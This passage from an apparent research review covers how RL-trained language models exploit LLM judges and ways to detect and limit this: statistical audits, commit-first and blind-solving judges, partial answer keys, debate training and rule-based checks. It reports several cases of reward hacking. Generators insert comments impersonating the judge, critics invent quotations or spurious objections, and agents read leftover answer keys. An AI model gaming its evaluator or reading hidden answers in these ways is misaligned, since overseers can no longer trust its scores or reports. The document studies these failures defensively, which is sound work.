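| Wrong answers per checkpoint | Standard error | Size of the rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.070 | 1.3 |
| 480 | 0.032 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 4.0 |

With 100 wrong answers, a rise of 0.09 is hard to tell from chance. It would take about 480 wrong answers to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A policy that is right 20% of the time produces that many on 600 questions, but one that is right 90% of the time needs 4,800 questions. Wang's 200 test problems were enough to estimate accuracy to within about 0.035, but the larger policy initially got only 78 wrong, too few for this kind of audit.

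Sampling several answers to each question helps less than it seems to, because a judge tends to make the same error on similar answers. If there are ten wrong answers to each of 100 questions, and the judge's errors on answers to the same question correlate at 0.3, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 270 independent ones.

These calculations require gold labels. A developer with that many labels hardly needs a held-out judge for the same questions, because the policy's accuracy already shows whether it is improving. The main reason to measure the judge's FPR is to learn how far to trust it on similar questions without labels. On those questions, the developer can ask people to check a random sample of the answers that both judges newly accept. If they check 50 and find no errors, the true error rate among such answers is probably below about 6%.

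### Making the judge solve the problem first

Zhou found that changing how a judge works helped much more than adding judges. In *commit-first judging*, the judge can see the policy's answer but must write its own before comparing the two, and it accepts only if they match. Prompting Qwen3-4B only to recompute the answer and reject it when uncertain left its FPR at 0.719 after self-play. Commit-first judging reduced this to 0.012, or about one wrong answer accepted in a sample of 128 questions. Llama-3.1-8B's FPR was also low with this method, at 0.035.

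Zhou also tested *blind solving*, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and that answer passes only if it matches the judge's. With this method, Qwen3-4B accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones on the full test set. When blind solving was used as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds (95% upper limit 1%). This reward prevented exploitation but barely changed the policy's accuracy in mathematics.

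Having the judge solve the problems blind also stopped exploits from transferring between families. Qwen3-4B had accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from the two exploiting Gemma policies it re-scored. With blind solving, it accepted only one or two of the 196 wrong answers on each seed.

A judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its FPR therefore can't exceed its own error rate on the problems that the policy gets wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of about 0.07. Its FPR under the recompute prompt was 0.719, about ten times that limit, so seeing the policy's answer must have influenced its verdicts.

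This limit is less reassuring when the policy is strong. Suppose a policy gets 90% of problems right and a judge solves 93%, but the judge's failures all fall among the 10% that the policy gets wrong. The judge then fails on 70% of those problems, and the limit rises from 0.07 to 0.70. How close its FPR comes to that limit depends on how often the two models give the same wrong answer. Zhou warns that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection, and a policy trained on this reward could learn to repeat the judge's mistakes. Zhou's experiments favoured the judge because the format suppressed the policy's reasoning and kept the policy much weaker than the judge.

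Making a judge commit to its own solution before judging can make it worse if it can't solve the task. On the coding problems, Qwen3-1.7B wrote mostly wrong solutions, and committing to one first increased the judge–truth gap of the programs it chose from 0.588 to 0.637. The gap for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.378 to 0.227, but Qwen3-14B did no better than Qwen3-8B.

The method also works only for tasks where good answers match each other. Two good essays can have little in common, so a judge can't use its own essay as an answer key. On Arena-Hard, one of Liu and colleagues' policies fooled GPT-4.1 even when the judge was instructed to write its own answer first.

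### Showing the evaluator some of the answers

A few gold labels can protect training on many unlabelled problems. When Rentschler and Roberts showed their self-evaluating policy the correct answer on 10% of the evaluation prompts, its accuracy no longer collapsed in long runs. When they showed it the answer on 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. In a training set the size of GSM8K's, 1% is about 75 problems.

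A hypothetical example shows how so few labels could matter. Suppose that when the evaluator can't see the correct answer, it gives a wrong solution a probability of 0.99 and a correct one 0.90. Under the logarithmic reward, the wrong solution scores 0.095 higher. Suppose that when the evaluator can see the answer, it gives the wrong solution 0.01 and the correct one 0.99, so the wrong solution scores 4.6 lower. If the evaluator sees the answer on 10% of prompts, the wrong solution scores 0.37 lower on average. If it sees the answer on only 1%, the wrong solution still scores 0.05 higher, about half its advantage without any labels.

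The real probabilities may be quite different, but the example fits the pattern Rentschler and Roberts observed. It also suggests that the labelled problems should resemble the unlabelled ones. If all the labels were for algebra, a policy could learn to be careful with algebra and keep exploiting the evaluator on other problems.

This experiment used one small policy on school mathematics, so the share of labels needed for other tasks is unknown.

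### Debate training

A judge that is weaker than the policy can't reliably check the policy's answers against its own solutions. In one mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues used a judge that solved only 67% of the test problems. Instead of asking it to solve them, they trained a second player to help it find mistakes.

In their debate setup, a generator writes a solution, a critic argues against it, and the frozen judge reads both before deciding whether the final answer is correct. One policy model learns both roles. The judge votes eight times on each solution. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remainder.

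Debate raised peak accuracy on held-out problems from 72.6% to 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap to training with the answer key. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic it declined with further training. This helps on tasks without an answer key, where developers can't tell which checkpoint is best. Unlike the debate generator, the generator without a critic also learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training.

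The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and shortening its responses, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply to the critic nearly restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge.

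In preliminary runs, using a frozen model as the critic worked no better than having no critic, so the benefit seems to depend on training the critic alongside the generator. Kenton and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training improved accuracy but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

The evidence for the two-point gain is weaker than it looks. The analysis pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and it treated several answers to the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge overstates the certainty of the result. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch for the generator. Slower learning could explain part of the delay in exploitation, although accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held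 steady. The study used only Gemini models and mathematics tasks, so it doesn't show whether debate would help on essays or stop exploits from transferring to another model family.

### Matching the check to the task

For questions with short, checkable answers, an answer key is the best reward if one exists. If only some questions have known answers, a developer can mix some of those into training and keep the rest for the audit. For the other questions, the developer can reward the policy for matching the answer of a strong model that hasn't seen the policy's solution. This is a better reward than a panel's grades, provided that the strong model can solve the questions the policy gets wrong. If the policy is stronger than any available judge, debate is worth trying, but it is harder to set up and there is still little evidence for it.

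A program can often check the result of a code or computer task. *SeekJudge* (2026) compared three judges as rewards for agents that operate a computer and used rule-based checks to audit every training attempt.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the rule-based pass rate | Rise that the rules did not confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
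| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

CUAJudge's scores showed more than twice as much progress as SeekJudge's, but the agent trained with CUAJudge improved only about half as much as the one trained with SeekJudge. Tests revealed this without a second judge. Tests have weaknesses too, so a developer should keep some out of training and out of the agent's reach. In early runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents could open files left from earlier evaluations and read the answer key.

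Ensembles and held-out judges are most useful for open-ended writing, where there are the fewest good options. A mixed panel can slow exploitation, and a stronger judge with different instructions can reveal when the judges' scores start to diverge. Changing the reward during training may also help. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that a trick for satisfying one criterion would not earn a reward every time. In the science runs with the 8B policy, this raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 50.4% to about 57%. The score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

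Programs can check some parts of open-ended work without a judge, such as whether a citation exists or a quotation matches its source. For the rest, human ratings of a random sample remain the best available check on whether the judges' approval means the writing has improved.
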